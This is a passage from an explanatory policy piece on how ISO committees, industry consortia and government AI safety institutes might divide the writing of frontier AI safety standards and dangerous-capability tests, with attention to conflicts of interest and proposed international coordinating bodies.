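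### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi think standards bodies should write the general rules on settled matters, and consortia and safety institutes should write the detailed tests. Manufacturers and inspectors of shipping containers need only a standard that sets dimensions and strength requirements. But Roberts and Ziosi think advanced AI also needs a layer of tests below the standard that change as models do.

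For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, give the testers the tools that real attackers would have, and report the results to a named executive. A safety institute would supply the attack exercises and replace them when models began to pass them all. The committee wouldn't need to reopen the standard each time, and auditors could certify that the developer had followed the procedure.

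The arrangement could leave the riskiest matters to bodies that are close to the developers. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum would benefit from tests that their own models pass. Safety institutes are more independent, but Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes' productive relationship with industry might affect their impartiality. An institute without regulatory powers needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so it risks losing access if it offends the developer.

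Keeping the work in SC 42 or JTC 21 wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because industry supplies many of the experts there too. If other groups did the work instead, the public would mainly lose procedural protections: the duty to answer comments, the countries' votes and the right of appeal. A general standard could restore some of these by accepting a test only if the organisation behind it discloses its funding, publishes its methods, explains how it answered criticism and lets an independent laboratory repeat the results. For catastrophic risks, a government could go further and accept only tests that a public institute had written or checked.

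These conditions would slow the faster bodies a little, but that seems acceptable. The EU code shows that about 1,000 people can comment on a text in nine months if independent experts make the final decisions. Somebody still has to set the pass mark under this division of work. If the standard only requires testing for dangerous abilities and the institute only supplies a score, the developer will decide what score is too high.

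Some subjects need to move from consortia to standards bodies once they are settled enough. Reporting of serious incidents is probably ready for a standard now, but tests for loss of human control are not. Without an agreed way to hand over a subject, a standards body might take it up too early, or a consortium might keep it because the work brings influence.

### The links that exist so far

MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, another group with many industry members, have liaisons to SC 42. MLCommons can use its liaison to align its benchmarks with the committee's planned document on testing language models. NIST, which houses the American safety institute, provides another link through its zero drafts. People also work across these groups. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* lists staff from MLCommons, the UK's AI Standards Hub and the Standards Council of Canada among its authors.

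In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi found that standards bodies appeared to have weak ties to the safety institutes, and there is little public sign that this has changed. This is the most important gap because the institutes have both technical knowledge of frontier models and some independence from the companies that build them.

Governments are discussing new international bodies that might help. Finland and Norway have led a call for an organisation to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed the call, and the EU backs it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, and its AI minister told reporters on 3 December 2026 that the world needed one very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). It isn't clear that either body would write standards. The Canadian name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark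 Carney once chaired. That board leaves most financial standards to specialised committees and tries to keep their work consistent. A similar board for AI could ask SC 42 for the general rules and the safety institutes for the tests, but it would have limited influence over the leading American developers without the US government's support.
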